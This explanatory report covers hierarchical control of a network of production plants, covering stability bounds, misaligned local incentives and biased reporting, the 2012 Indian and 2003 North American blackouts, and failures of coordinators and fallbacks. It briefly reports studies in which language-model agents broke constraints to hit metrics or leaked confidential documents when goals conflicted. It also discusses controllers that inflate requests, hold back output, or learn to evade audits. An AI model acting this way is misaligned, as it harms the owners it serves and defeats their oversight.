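In *Time Scale Separation and Hierarchical Control with the Koopman Operator*, Bakker (2025) trained neural networks to represent a fast and a slow oscillator that affect each other. The method turns their complicated behaviour into approximately linear equations, which are much easier to analyse. Bakker penalised the model during training whenever those equations were unstable. This makes a stable model more likely, but it is weaker than a stability certificate and easily mistaken for one, because it does not prove that the original oscillators are stable.

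Bakker then measured how feedback between the two speeds affected the slow part of the model. With the feedback, the smallest change to the equations that could make that part unstable fell by about four-fifths, from 0.00425 to 0.00081. The feedback also raised the lower bound on the largest temporary growth of a deviation from 3.5 to 7.8 times its initial size. A ten-tonne shortage that grew nearly eightfold before dying out could empty a plant's warehouse, even though the model counts as stable. These figures describe one artificial pair of oscillators, but they are a good reason to ask how large a temporary deviation can get, as well as whether the system is stable.

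Neither result certifies a language model as a controller. The proof by Di Gregorio and colleagues comes closer, since it covers a real calculation that stops early. But it describes the optimiser by a fixed mathematical update rule, and a language model that writes plans in words has no rule simple enough to analyse in this way.

Certifying a fixed program around the model is more practical. Suppose a conventional controller halves a plant's deviation from its target every hour, and ordinary code lets the language model add or subtract at most ten tonnes each hour. By the same calculation as for the root's weekly mismatch, the plant ends up within 20 tonnes of its target. This bound holds whatever the model outputs, even if the model changes or its outputs jump or contradict each other.

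In return, the owner accepts that the model can't make a large correction even when one is right, and that deviations are guaranteed only to stay small, not to disappear. The bounds also add up across the network. An error with a common cause could leave all 1,000 plants 20 tonnes short at once, a national shortage of 20,000 tonnes. Limiting the total separately would require a coordinator that can enforce the limit.

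## Misaligned objectives: when local goals differ from the common one

A tree can be stable and have good information but still serve its owner badly if its controllers pursue the wrong goals. Each leaf controller acts on a local measure of success, such as its plant's profit, and improving that measure does not always improve the result for the network.

One reason is that the local measure may leave out effects on others. Suppose 100 plants share a cold store that is already full. An extra tonne earns a plant 30 but displaces half a tonne of other goods, which spoil, causing a loss of 50 that is shared equally by all 100 plants. A plant that makes ten extra tonnes gains 300 and bears only 5 of the 500 loss it causes. If every plant does the same, each gains 300 but loses 500, so every plant is 200 worse off even though each controller made the best choice for its own plant.

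A measure can also be a poor stand-in for the goal, even when no plant affects another. Suppose the owner wants people to eat the product but scores each leaf controller on the tonnes shipped. A controller can raise its score by shipping ten tonnes with six hours of shelf life left. All ten tonnes count toward the score, even though the shops throw most of them away.

In the remaining case, a controller gains by misreporting what it needs. Suppose film is scarce and the region usually grants 80% of each request. A plant's leaf controller that needs 100 rolls can get them by asking for 125. If every plant inflates its requests this way, the region can grant only 64% of each, and a plant that asked for only the 100 rolls it needs would get 64.

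This can happen even when a single organisation owns all the agents. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) lists "mixed motive dynamics", in which agents pursuing individually rational objectives produce a worse result together, among six main ways that teams of language-model agents fail inside one organisation. The follow-up, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), adds that when several organisations share an environment, none of them can control the whole, and misaligned incentives cause new failures. A plant network with many owners would have this problem, because its coordinators could not simply rewrite a leaf controller's goal.

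### How much a biased report can convey

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed a sender who has information that a receiver needs but who wants a somewhat different decision. In the basic model, messages don't directly affect either side's payoff, and the receiver can't check them. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, the sender in effect reveals only which of several intervals the true value lies in. In *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria exist and confirmed the theorem.

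Suppose a plant needs between 0 and 100 tonnes from a regional store, with every amount equally likely, and only its leaf controller has the exact figure. The region's target is to deliver exactly what the plant needs, while the leaf controller's target is five tonnes more. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the delivery and its own target.

Exact reports can't last. If the region believed every figure, the leaf controller would add five tonnes. If the region then subtracted five, the leaf controller would add ten. But three coarse reports can work:

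| Report | Plant's need (tonnes) | Region delivers (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0–13.3 | 6.7 |
| Medium | 13.3–46.7 | 30 |
| High | 46.7–100 | 73.3 |

A plant that needs 40 tonnes would like 45. Reporting "medium" would bring it 30 tonnes, and reporting "high" would bring it 73.3. Because 30 is closer to 45, the plant truthfully reports "medium".

The limit on the number of reports comes from the plants at the borders. Let needs run from 0 to 1, and let *b* be the sender's bias, here 0.05. At a border, the delivery that the sender wants must lie halfway between the two deliveries on offer, which requires each interval to be 4*b* wider than the one below it. If the lowest interval has width *w*, then *N* intervals have a total width of *Nw* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*, and this has to equal 1. Since *w* must be positive,

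2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1

With *b* = 1/20, the left side is 0.6 for three intervals and 1.2 for four, so three is the maximum. With *b* = 1/4, it is already 1 for two intervals, so the sender can convey nothing. Fewer messages than the maximum are always possible, because a receiver who ignores all reports gives the sender no reason to make them informative.

The coarseness of the reports leads to larger errors than the bias itself would. With three possible reports, the region's typical (root-mean-square) error is 12.6 tonnes, compared with 28.9 if it received no report. If it let the leaf controller take what it wanted, the error would be five tonnes. When the bias is small and the store can spare the goods, the region does better to let the leaf controller decide than to decide from slanted reports.

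### When an intermediary relays the report

In a tree with two levels of coordinators, the report reaches the root through the region. If the region passes it on unchanged, the limit stays the same. Suppose instead that the root makes the deliveries and the region's objective is for each plant to get 15 tonnes more than it needs. When the region receives "low", the best delivery by its objective is about 21.7 tonnes. That is closer to the 30 tonnes delivered for "medium" than to the 6.7 delivered for "low", so it passes on "medium". The root has to account for this and can no longer rely on the difference between the two reports. At most two reports can remain reliable, one for needs below 40 tonnes and one for needs above, and the root's typical error rises from 12.6 to 15.3 tonnes.

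Attila Ambrus, Eduardo Azevedo and Yuichiro Kamada studied chains of this kind in *Hierarchical Cheap Talk* (2013). They proved that self-interested intermediaries can't improve on direct communication as long as everyone follows a predictable strategy.

An intermediary that randomises can help. Suppose the leaf controller's bias is 25 tonnes, so that direct reports convey nothing. A relay then changes one in six "high" reports to "low" at random, and everyone knows that it does. Because "low" reports now include some from plants with large needs, the best delivery is 30 tonnes after a "low" report and 60 after a "high" one. A plant that needs ten tonnes would like 35, which is closer to 30 than to 60, so it reports "low". If the relay passed on every report unchanged, a "low" report would bring so little that plants with small needs would report "high" as well. The random relay reduces the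 typical error from 28.9 to 25.2 tonnes. But it has to make its changes in the right direction and at the right rate, so there is no reason to expect this benefit from a language model that garbles reports by accident.

### Why a good month can be punished

Owners often base next month's target on this month's output. The economist Martin Weitzman analysed the consequences in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980). Suppose a plant earns a reward *B* for every tonne above its target, and each month the owner moves the target by a fraction λ of the difference between output and target. One extra tonne earns *B* now. It also raises the next target by λ tonnes, the one after by λ(1 − λ), and so on, and each increase reduces a later reward. If the controller values a reward next month at 1/(1 + *r*) of the same reward today, these later losses add up to *B*λ/(*r* + λ). The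 extra tonne is therefore worth only

*B* × *r*/(*r* + λ)

With a reward of 10, λ = 0.2 and *r* = 0.05, the tonne is worth 2 to the controller. If making it causes wear that costs 3, the controller doesn't make it, even though the advertised reward is more than three times the cost. The owner also never finds out how much the plant could have made, so targets based on past output can hide the capacity they are meant to reveal.

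The more weight a controller gives to the future, the more it holds back. Engineers who train a controller by *reinforcement learning*, in which it learns from rewards, set this weight with a discount factor. A factor of 0.99 per month would reduce the value of the extra tonne to about 0.5. If the controller counted only the current month's rewards, the tonne would keep its full value of 10, but it would also neglect maintenance whose benefits come later.

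Basing each plant's target on the output of similar plants avoids the trade-off, because a plant's extra tonne no longer raises its own target. However, this assumes that the plants act independently. If all 100 run the same model, they may all learn to hold back output, and the comparison would not reveal it.

### Losing intent on the way down

Coordinators with their own goals can also distort the directives they pass on. In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967), Oliver Williamson assumed that a fixed share of the top's intent survives each handover. If the share is 90%, the plant network's two handovers preserve 81% of the root's intent, and a third would reduce this to 73%. Williamson used this compounding loss to explain why firms don't grow without limit.

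Multiplying the losses from bias at each level can overstate the total. A bias shared by two levels may act only once. If a region ignores hospitals because its score doesn't include them, a leaf controller that also ignores them causes no further loss. Biases can also offset each other, as when a region inflates every target by 10% and its plants make 10% less than it asks.

Multiplication also leaves out feedback. If the root orders 1,000 extra tonnes and gets 810, it can order the missing 190. At the same rate of loss it gets another 154, for a total of 964. This works for tonnes because the root measures them, but repeating the order would not restore a hospital priority that nobody counts. Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz showed in 1978 that whether loss of control limits a firm's size depends on how supervisors check the work, not just on the number of levels.

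A percentage is an odd measure of how much of a directive's intent is preserved, because some conditions matter more than others. If a directive has ten conditions and loses the contamination test, it has lost more than a tenth of its intent.

### Who should decide when coordination matters

If reports are slanted and directives lose their meaning, it may be better to let the plants decide, though the usual objection is that they would fail to coordinate. *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) tests this objection with a model of two divisions that must each adapt to local conditions and coordinate with each other.

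Suppose two plants sell under one brand. One plant's customers prefer 40 grams of sugar per kilogram and the other's prefer 60. Each plant's loss is the square of the difference between its recipe and its customers' taste, plus the square of the difference between the two recipes. A coordinator given both tastes minimises the total loss by choosing 48 and 52 grams, which gives each plant a loss of 80. But if the first plant falsely reports a taste of 30, the coordinator chooses 42 and 48. The first plant's loss falls to 40 while the other's rises to 180.

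The more the recipes need to match, the closer together the coordinator sets them, and the more each plant exaggerates to shift the compromise in its favour. Messages between the plants also become more accurate, because each plant needs the other to know which recipe it will choose. The coordinator still receives more accurate messages than the plants send each other, but the difference shrinks. A plant that decides for itself also uses its exact knowledge of its own customers, which the coordinator knows only roughly. Alonso and colleagues show that decentralised decisions can therefore be better however important coordination is, provided each manager cares nearly as much about the other plant as about their own. When managers are strongly self-interested and coordination matters, it is better for the coordinator to decide.

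The model shows that the plants' dependence on each other is not enough to justify a coordinator with full authority. It has only two equal divisions, one round of messages and no payments between them, so it doesn't show what happens with 100 plants.

### India's blackouts of July 2012

India's grid, which has a tree of state, regional and national control centres, collapsed on both 30 and 31 July 2012. The official Enquiry Committee (2012) concluded that no single factor was responsible, but conflicting goals appear at several points in its account.

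A failed monsoon had raised demand in the north, while rain had lowered it in the west, so a lot of power was flowing north. The grid operator's preliminary *Report on the Grid Disturbances on 30th July and 31st July 2012* (2012) shows that at 2:30 a.m. on 30 July, Uttar Pradesh was drawing 861 megawatts more than scheduled, Haryana 518 and Punjab 325. In the west, states were drawing about 2,300 megawatts less than scheduled, and the Sipat power station was producing 398 megawatts more. The western regional centre asked Sipat to reduce its output, but Sipat refused because a new unit was about to be declared ready for commercial operation.

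According to the Enquiry Committee, the first collapse developed as follows:

1. Planned and forced outages had left only one main alternating-current circuit between the western and northern regions, running from Bina through Gwalior to Agra.
2. The northern regional centre told its states to disconnect customers, and the western centre told its members to generate less. The state centres' logs recorded disconnections, but the flow on the line hardly fell.
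3. At 2:33 a.m., a protective relay disconnected the section from Bina to Gwalior, which was carrying about 1,450 megawatts. There was no fault. The relay had mistaken the high current and low voltage of a heavily loaded line for one.
4. The power then took a long detour through the eastern region. The northern generators fell out of step with the others, and within four seconds the north had lost its remaining alternating-current links.
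5. The north was now short of about 5,800 megawatts. Automatic relays should have been able to disconnect about 10,000 megawatts of demand, but they gave little relief. The region collapsed, cutting off a load of about 36,000 megawatts.

The next day, much the same lines were out of service, and the regional centres issued similar instructions and got a similarly small response. At 1 p.m. the same section tripped again. This time the northern, eastern and north-eastern regions all collapsed, in a blackout that affected about 48,000 megawatts.

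The states had a financial reason to keep to their schedules, but it didn't account for danger on individual lines. A utility that departed from its schedule faced a charge linked to the grid's frequency, which falls when the whole grid is short of power. Just before the two collapses, supply and demand were nearly balanced overall, and the frequency was 49.68 and 49.84 hertz, close to the target of 50. The charge was therefore small despite the danger on one line.

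Orders did not make up for the weak price. A state that obeyed would have cut off its own customers, while every state in the region shared the benefit. The Enquiry Committee found that disobeying regional centres was an old problem, that the largest legal penalty was small compared with the possible damage, and that some penalties and many deviation charges remained unpaid. An existing congestion charge would have addressed the overloaded line directly, but the national centre said the rules did not let it apply this charge when an unplanned outage caused the congestion. The Committee traced the restriction to a procedure that the national centre itself had drafted, and found it inconsistent with the underlying regulation.

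The northern states were not solely to blame. Frontline's *Behind the collapse* (2012), a magazine article from the following month, argues that overdrawing was routine and that the control centres should have isolated lines or brought in more power. The operator's figures partly support this view. Four northern states drew about 1,900 megawatts too much, but the region's other members drew about 1,400 too little, so the net excess was less than 500. The line was also within its thermal limit when the relay tripped. But the control rooms had warning. The regional centres recognised the overload and gave instructions, and CAG's *Report No. 18 of 2014* (2014), by India's state auditor, describes a near miss on 29 July. Misaligned incentives help explain why nobody relieved the line in time, although they did not trip it.

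The Enquiry Committee recommended phasing out the frequency-linked charge as a means of control and paying for reserve generation instead. It also recommended stronger penalties and more independence for the control centres, so that a state's centre could act for the security of the grid.

### Experiments with AI agents that have local targets

There are few experiments on this question, and most are artificial. The clearest case of an objective that omits an agent's effect on others is the beer game experiment by Jiang and colleagues, in which a stronger model lowered one agent's costs but raised costs for the supply chain as a whole. A more capable leaf controller therefore does not necessarily help the network.

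*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested how language models behave when their target is a poor proxy for the real goal. It gave 12 models 40 workplace tasks in which success depended on a performance figure that could be improved by breaking a legal, ethical or safety constraint. Nine of the models broke the constraint in 30–50% of cases. Some versions of the tasks explicitly ordered the models to achieve the result, so part of this may be obedience rather than a response to the target. The designers also made the constraint an obstacle to success, which it usually isn't in everyday work.

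Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models as agents with email access in fictional companies. In one scenario, the company's new strategy conflicted with the agent's original goal, and some models leaked confidential documents to an outsider who shared that goal. The result is a reason to update every leaf controller's instructions when the root's goal changes. It doesn't show how often a plant controller would resist, because Anthropic deliberately left the agents few other ways to pursue their goals and newer models have replaced the ones tested.

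None of these tests had two levels of coordinators or measured whether agents slant routine reports to get larger quotas. For a tree like the plant network, the economic theory is still more detailed than the experimental evidence.

### Which results apply to controllers that the owner trains

The theory was written for managers who want money and leisure, so parts of it may not apply to software. The problems of external effects and poor stand-in measures carry over fully, because they depend on what a controller maximises rather than on human nature. A strong optimiser may also find gaps in a measure that a busy manager would never look for.

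Strategic reporting carries over only if the controller's score depends on what the coordinator does with the report. A program that forecasts a plant's needs, and is scored purely on how close its forecasts come to later measurements, gains nothing by exaggerating. A single controller trained to write the requests and maximise the plant's profit does have a motive to exaggerate. A language model may also infer from its instructions that a larger request would serve its goal, without any training to do so. The limit of three messages is only a rough guide here because it assumes that both sides have fully adapted to each other.

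The ratchet effect occurs only if a controller looks beyond the next change of target, and the owner can choose how far ahead it looks. In the model by Alonso and colleagues, the owner can also choose how much weight each plant gives to the other. If each plant gives the other as much weight as itself, neither has any reason to exaggerate, and the choice between central and local decisions depends on delay, computing capacity and the quality of the reports. Owners can't adjust human managers this way. But a setting in the training software doesn't prove what a controller has learned to pursue, and if the plants belong to different companies, each company will choose the weights that suit it.

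### Testing the remedies

The most direct remedy is a shared reward. If every leaf controller's score is the profit of the whole region, an extra tonne that earns 30 and destroys 50 lowers the score by 20, so controllers are no longer rewarded for overfilling the cold store. But such a score is hard to learn from, because a regional total hides small changes in one plant. With the same daily variation as in the earlier example of a faulty plant, a change that adds one tonne a day stands out by two standard errors after about 100 days in the plant's own figures, but after about 10,000 days in the regional total. A simulation can supply that many days, but it has to include the cold store.

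Charging each plant for its effects on others gives it a clearer signal. With a charge of 50 for each extra tonne in the full store, the plant loses 20 per tonne and stops adding more. However, the charge has to change with what is scarce. When the store is half empty, an extra tonne spoils nothing, and a fixed charge of 50 would prevent a harmless gain of 30. India's frequency charge had the opposite fault and stayed low while a line was overloaded. Such charges also don't solve the problem of the nearly expired goods, because those harm no other plant. For those, the owner has to change the measure, for example by counting tonnes sold instead of tonnes shipped.

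Audits can discourage false reports if the penalty is large enough. If 25 unnecessary rolls of film are worth 200 to a plant and the region checks 5% of requests, the penalty has to exceed 4,000 to make exaggeration unprofitable. A token penalty achieves very little. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) adds messages that carry a penalty for misreporting, and shows that as the penalty becomes small, the outcome approaches that of Crawford and Sobel's model, in which there is no penalty.

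It is better to make false reports impossible when the owner can. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts messages that carry no penalty for lying with verifiable ones, where a sender can withhold information but can't lie. In the plant network, ordinary code could attach a stock meter reading to every request. If the coordinator treats a missing reading as a full warehouse, a plant has little to gain from withholding it. India's regional centres could make this kind of check by comparing the states' logs with the measured flow on the line. This revealed the problem, but no one had an effective way to act on it.

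A penalty affects a learned controller only if it enters the training or triggers a rule that blocks the request. Training on audit results also rewards every false report that the audit misses. An owner should therefore keep some checks out of the training and use them only to find out whether the controller has become more honest or merely harder to catch.

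## Lost coordinators and cut branches

Controllers in a tree can also lose contact with one another altogether. Exactly one path joins any two of them, so a broken link or a failed coordinator isolates everything below it. If a regional coordinator fails, its 100 plants lose contact with the root and with each other, even though every plant still works.

### How much one failure isolates

| What fails | Plants that lose contact with the root | Share of the network |
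|---|---|---|
| One plant's link to its region | 1 | 0.1% |
| A regional coordinator, or its link to the root | 100 | 10% |
| The root | 1,000 | 100% |

How much a plant loses depends on which part of the tree fails. If only a region's link to the root breaks, the regional coordinator can still move stock among its 100 plants. If the root fails, all ten regions keep working, but no coordinator moves stock between them.

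Suppose every coordinator and every link works 99.9% of the time, independently of the others. The path from a leaf controller to the root consists of a link, the regional coordinator, another link and the root itself. All four work 0.999⁴, or 99.6%, of the time, so the path is down for 35 hours a year, compared with about nine for each part. An extra level would add one coordinator and one link, which would increase the path's downtime by about 17 hours a year.

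On average, four of the 1,000 plants have no path to the root. The plants' own links, the regional coordinators, the regional links and the root each account for about one of these four. These failures differ greatly in size and frequency. At least one plant's own link is down 63% of the time, some region has lost contact about 2% of the time, and the root is down 0.1% of the time. All 1,021 coordinators and links work at once only 36% of the time, so the owner has to treat some loss of contact as normal.

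### Silent nodes in relay trees

Missing messages also weaken a tree's ability to correct errors. *Detection Performance in Balanced Binary Relay Trees with Node and Link Failures* (Zhang, Chong and colleagues, 2012) extends the analysis of pairwise voting trees to trees whose nodes and links sometimes fail. A failure removes the whole branch below it, and a node that receives only one message passes it on unchanged.

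Let *p* be the probability that a node or its upward link fails, and *q*ₖ the probability that the node above receives nothing from a node at level *k*. A node stays silent if neither of its children gets through, or if it has a message but fails to deliver it. Therefore

*q*ₖ₊₁ = *q*ₖ² + (1 − *q*ₖ²)*p*

If *p* is 10% at every level, *q* settles at about 11%, and adding more leaves can't push it lower.

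Failures can raise the root's error rate more than tenfold. In a pairwise tree with 16 leaves that are each wrong 10% of the time, the root is wrong 0.21% of the time if nothing fails. With 10% failures at every level, the formulas give an error rate of 2.4% when the root receives anything. If the same 16 leaves report directly to one centre and 10% of their votes go missing, the centre's error rate only rises from about 0.003% to 0.008%. The tree suffers more because a failure just below its root removes eight votes instead of one.

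Zhang and colleagues proved that the tree's error rate falls as fast as it would without failures only if failures become rapidly rarer towards the root. Roughly, the failure probability has to be squared every two levels, so 10% at the leaves must fall to 1% two levels up, 0.01% four levels up and one in 100 million six levels up. The plant network has too few levels for these rates to matter much, but reliability still matters most near the top.

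### Noticing that a coordinator is missing

A leaf controller that receives no messages can't distinguish between a failed coordinator, a broken link and a coordinator with nothing new to send. The usual remedy is a *heartbeat*, a short message that the coordinator sends at fixed intervals. Suppose each plant should receive one every minute, and 1% get lost at random. If a plant raises an alarm after one missing heartbeat, the network has about 14,400 false alarms a day. If it waits for three in a row, the network has one or two a day, but the plant detects a real loss two minutes later than it would after one.

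Ordinary code should do this counting, because a timer doesn't need to diagnose faults, and language models are often wrong when they try. Zhang and colleagues' study, which added delays to five systems of language-model agents, also asked language models to diagnose ten kinds of injected fault from the records of single runs. The best model named the right kind of fault in 24.8% of cases, and none got both the kind and the location right in more than 22%. A timeout is probably easier to recognise than some of the other faults, such as a bypassed safety check.

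The North American blackout of 14 August 2003 shows what can happen when nobody notices the loss. FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio, ran its local grid, and MISO, the regional reliability coordinator, monitored a wider area. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), both lost important warning tools on the same afternoon:

1. At 12:15 p.m., MISO's *state estimator*, a program that combines measurements with a model of the grid, stopped giving reliable results because the model included a line that was out of service. An analyst corrected this by 1 p.m. but forgot to switch the automatic five-minute runs back on, and went to lunch.
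2. At 2:14 p.m., FirstEnergy's alarm software stopped working. The control room received no more alarms, and nothing told the operators that the alarms had failed.
3. At 2:32 p.m., a neighbouring utility phoned to say that a line had briefly disconnected. FirstEnergy had no alarm or record of this.
4. At about 2:40 p.m., MISO's staff discovered that the estimator was not running automatically. They restarted it, but it failed again because another line, supervised by a different coordinator, had gone out of service.
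5. At 2:41 p.m., the main server for FirstEnergy's alarms failed. A backup took over and failed 13 minutes later. The system paged technical staff, but for more than an hour nobody in the control room grasped what had happened.
6. MISO's tools were fully back at 4:04 p.m., about two minutes before the cascade of failures began.

The blackout affected an estimated 50 million people, and some areas had no power for four days. The links between the two levels had not failed, and FirstEnergy's computers generally kept collecting valid measurements and sending them to others. But MISO could not promptly test what would happen if another line failed, and FirstEnergy's operators used outdated information to discount outside warnings. The two faults had separate causes and overlapped partly because each lasted so long. MISO's tools were out of use for almost four hours.

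Operators in FirstEnergy's control room could not tell from the silence whether the grid was healthy or the alarms had failed. A heartbeat signal from the alarm software would have let them tell the difference. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by NERC, the organisation responsible for grid reliability standards, found that more than 90 minutes passed before operators began to suspect that the alarms had failed. It also noted that no specific procedure required FirstEnergy to warn MISO. A warning would have been less useful than usual that day because MISO's own tools were not working properly.

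The Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* reports that investigators concluded FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting part of its system in the Cleveland area. Its operators didn't know the grid was in danger, so they had no reason to do this.

### Holding the last directive or following a local rule

Once a leaf controller detects the loss, it needs a *fallback*, a rule for what to do without its coordinator. The simplest is to hold the last directive, which suits short interruptions in steady conditions. If the directive was 50 tonnes a day and demand then rises by one tonne every day, the plant is only 15 tonnes short in total after five days.

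Holding the last directive fails much sooner when that directive was a temporary correction. Suppose a region is 1,000 tonnes short and the coordinator orders 200 extra tonnes an hour, then fails. The plants make up the shortage in five hours, but if they continue, after ten hours they have a surplus of 1,000 tonnes. An expiry time of five hours would prevent this, provided the plants have another rule to follow afterwards.

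That rule might be for each plant to keep its own stock at 200 tonnes and stay within fixed limits. It works if the plant is stable by itself and has little effect on others. But 100 plants might share a cold store that holds 1,000 tonnes. If each plant's local rule permits deliveries of 12 tonnes, together they may try to deliver 1,200. A limit of ten tonnes per plant would be safe, but any space one plant didn't need would stay empty.

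Local rules can also do harm when many plants apply them at once. If each plant orders 20 extra rolls of film as a precaution whenever it loses contact, one broken link adds 20 rolls, but the failure of a regional coordinator serving 100 plants adds 2,000. Testing the rule in one plant would not reveal this problem.

### Electing a substitute

During a long outage, the plants may need a substitute coordinator to manage the shared store or move stock between them. The remaining controllers can elect one only if they can still exchange messages. In a pure tree they can't, because the failed coordinator was their only connection, so they need extra links that the owner installed beforehand.

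The main danger is having two coordinators in charge. Suppose a regional coordinator and its standby lose contact with each other, but both can still reach the plants. The standby takes over, while the original carries on. If both correct the same shortage, their combined gain can exceed the stability limit.

A majority rule prevents a region from having two coordinators. Suppose five machines each vote once per round, and a coordinator needs three votes to act. Any two groups of three share at least one machine, so two coordinators can't win the same round. If a broken link divides the machines into groups of three and two, the group of three can elect a coordinator and the other group has to use a different fallback. If they split into groups of two, two and one, no group can elect a coordinator, so the rule sometimes leaves the region without one. A coordinator and a single standby also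 need a third voter, because with only two machines a majority means both.

The old coordinator may resume after a long pause and keep sending directives because it has no record of the election. If every directive's number begins with the voting round, leaf controllers that have heard from the new coordinator will reject the old one's directives as outdated.

A substitute also needs to know what its predecessor had already ordered, or it will order the same tonnes again. Copying the predecessor's records solves that problem but can copy its mistakes too. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of teams of language-model agents. A language model judged that restoring an agent to its state just before the first error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, it judged that the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule,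 so the restored agent would have repeated it. No person has checked these judgements, so the numbers are rough. Still, a standby should recheck the plan against fresh reports from the plants before continuing it. FirstEnergy's backup took over the same applications as the main server, so any fault in the software could have moved with them.

### Shutting down

Stopping is the right fallback when it is safe and continuing without coordination is not. A plant that needs the region's test result before it can release a batch should hold the batch if it can't reach the region. But shutting down is a dangerous general rule for plants that make something people need every day, because losing one regional coordinator would then stop a tenth of national output even though every plant still worked.

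On 4 October 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were down for more than five hours, according to Good Morning America's *What to know about Facebook's massive outage*. Part of the cause was a local rule that made each site withdraw from service when it lost contact with the centre:

1. During routine maintenance, a command meant to check the capacity of Facebook's backbone, the network that connects its data centres, disconnected the backbone instead. Engadget reports that a bug in an internal audit system failed to block the command.
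2. Smaller sites run the DNS servers, which translate names such as a web address into the numerical addresses of machines. Facebook (2021) explained that these servers stop announcing their location to the rest of the internet if they can't reach the data centres, because this usually indicates an unhealthy connection.
3. With the entire backbone gone, every site met this condition. They all withdrew, and nobody outside could find Facebook's DNS servers.
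4. The failure also affected the tools that engineers use for diagnosis, as Facebook (2021) said in its first statement. Engineers had to go to the data centres, where security measures slowed them down.
5. Once the backbone was back, they restored services gradually. Data Center Dynamics quotes a company executive as saying that power use had dropped by tens of megawatts at individual data centres, and that a sudden return could endanger equipment from electrical systems to caches.

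The rule made sense for one site with a bad connection, since users would then reach a healthy site instead. A commenter on NANOG, a mailing list for network operators, pointed out that it makes much less sense when the whole fleet classifies itself as isolated. In the same discussion, Slabbert (2021) described an alternative in which isolated servers receive traffic again if no better ones remain, even though their data may be out of date. This would have kept Facebook's DNS servers reachable, leaving engineers with one fewer failure to fix, but it would not have restored Facebook by itself because the data centres still couldn't communicate with each other.

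A plant that has lost contact has the same difficulty, because it can't detect whether 99 others are about to stop as well. Links to plants in other regions would let it check. Without them, each plant could wait for a random time between one and eleven hours before stopping. If 100 plants lost contact together, about ten would stop per hour after the first hour, giving the owner time to intervene. A single plant with a real fault might also keep running for up to eleven hours, though, so this rule suits ordinary production but not suspected contamination. Random delays also help on restart, when many plants might otherwise send requests to the coordinator or draw extra power at once.

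### Lost messages in teams of language models

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, tested how teams of language-model agents cope with communication faults. They carried out more than 29,000 runs on 100 tasks, including shopping websites, office work and software repair, using three language models. A program deliberately lost, delayed or altered messages between the agents. They compared three arrangements:

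- In the *sequential* workflow, a planner instructed a worker, the worker sent its evidence to a verifier, and the verifier passed it to an agent that made the final decision.
- The *flat* workflow kept this chain and added a direct route that carried the worker's evidence to the deciding agent.
- In the *hierarchical* workflow, a supervisor delegated the task to a worker, then received and checked the evidence itself.

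With faults, the flat workflow succeeded in 53.0% of runs, the sequential one in 3.3% and the hierarchical one in 3.2%. The flat workflow contained the whole chain as well as a second path, so these figures show the value of a second path, not that organisations without levels are better than trees. When the worker's evidence went missing, the flat workflow's success rate was over 66 percentage points higher than either alternative's. When the fault occurred before the evidence reached the second path, the difference was less than one point.

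The choice of faults also favoured the flat workflow. Five of the six faults in the main comparison affected the worker's evidence on its way to the next agent, and the second route carried a copy made before the fault. A different mix of faults would have given a different average. Some tasks required the expected evidence as well as the right answer, so a run with the right answer could still count as a failure.

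The hierarchy had only one supervisor and one worker, so it had no intermediate level and the supervisor had no other workers' reports to compare. Its 3.2% figure therefore can't be used as an estimate for a region with 100 plants. The sequential workflow had an almost identical result, which suggests that the single path was responsible, and a larger tree would have the same weakness on every branch.

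Measuring again can make up for lost information, as a second path can. In some website tasks, agents looked up information repeatedly. A lookup result went missing in 110 runs of the sequential and hierarchical workflows with one of the models. In 82 of these runs, the agents later received another table of results, and 74 of them succeeded. All 28 runs without a later table failed. A regional coordinator can likewise recover from a missing stock report by asking the plant again, as long as the figure is still available.

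Changing the language model helped much less than changing the workflow, since even a more capable model cannot use evidence it does not receive. On a matched set of runs, switching models fixed 0.2% to 4.5% of failures, while switching to the flat workflow fixed 19.3% to 27.0%.

### Failures that nobody sees

Some losses of information go unnoticed at first. Among failures with complete records, 20.7% were silent, meaning the run continued with no immediate sign of trouble and later failed. The share was 76.2% when part of the evidence was missing from an otherwise normal message, compared with 2.3% when a whole request went missing and zero when the worker's whole evidence message did.

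The second route barely reduced silent failures, which occurred in 17.6% of sequential runs and 16.6% of flat ones. Because the flat workflow had far fewer failures overall, more than half of its failures were silent. A plant's report that lacks its contamination result is therefore more dangerous than no report, unless ordinary code checks that every required field is present.

Zhou and colleagues also tested remedies. Resending lost messages and discarding duplicates corrected 67.9% of 106 failures. Checking the evidence and refetching it if something was missing or wrong corrected only the other 32.1%. In a further test, refetching rescued all 18 runs of the sequential workflow when a fault corrupted only the first delivery. It rescued none when the fault also corrupted the repeat deliveries, although the flat workflow still succeeded through its second route. When the fault reached every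 route, both workflows failed in all 18 runs.

A fallback can hide the loss of a coordinator. Wang and colleagues searched the records of 58 runs in which an orchestrator directed several agents. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter rejected a call from the orchestrator and ended its work. In 25 of these, the surrounding program then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. These counts of crashes come from a simple text search, unlike the judgements about restoring agents. Annotators blamed another agent for 21 of the 25 failures. An automatic fallback in the plant network should therefore mark everything it sends as fallback output, so that nobody mistakes a default target for a directive from a working coordinator.

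### What a second path costs

An owner can add standby coordinators, links between regions, or both. The table again assumes that each part works 99.9% of the time, and also that controllers switch to the spare path instantly and correctly.

| Addition | Extra coordinators | Extra links | Time per year a plant has no path to the root |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 35 hours |
| A ring of links between neighbouring regional coordinators | 0 | 10 | 26 hours |
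| A standby root linked to every region | 1 | 10 | 18 hours |
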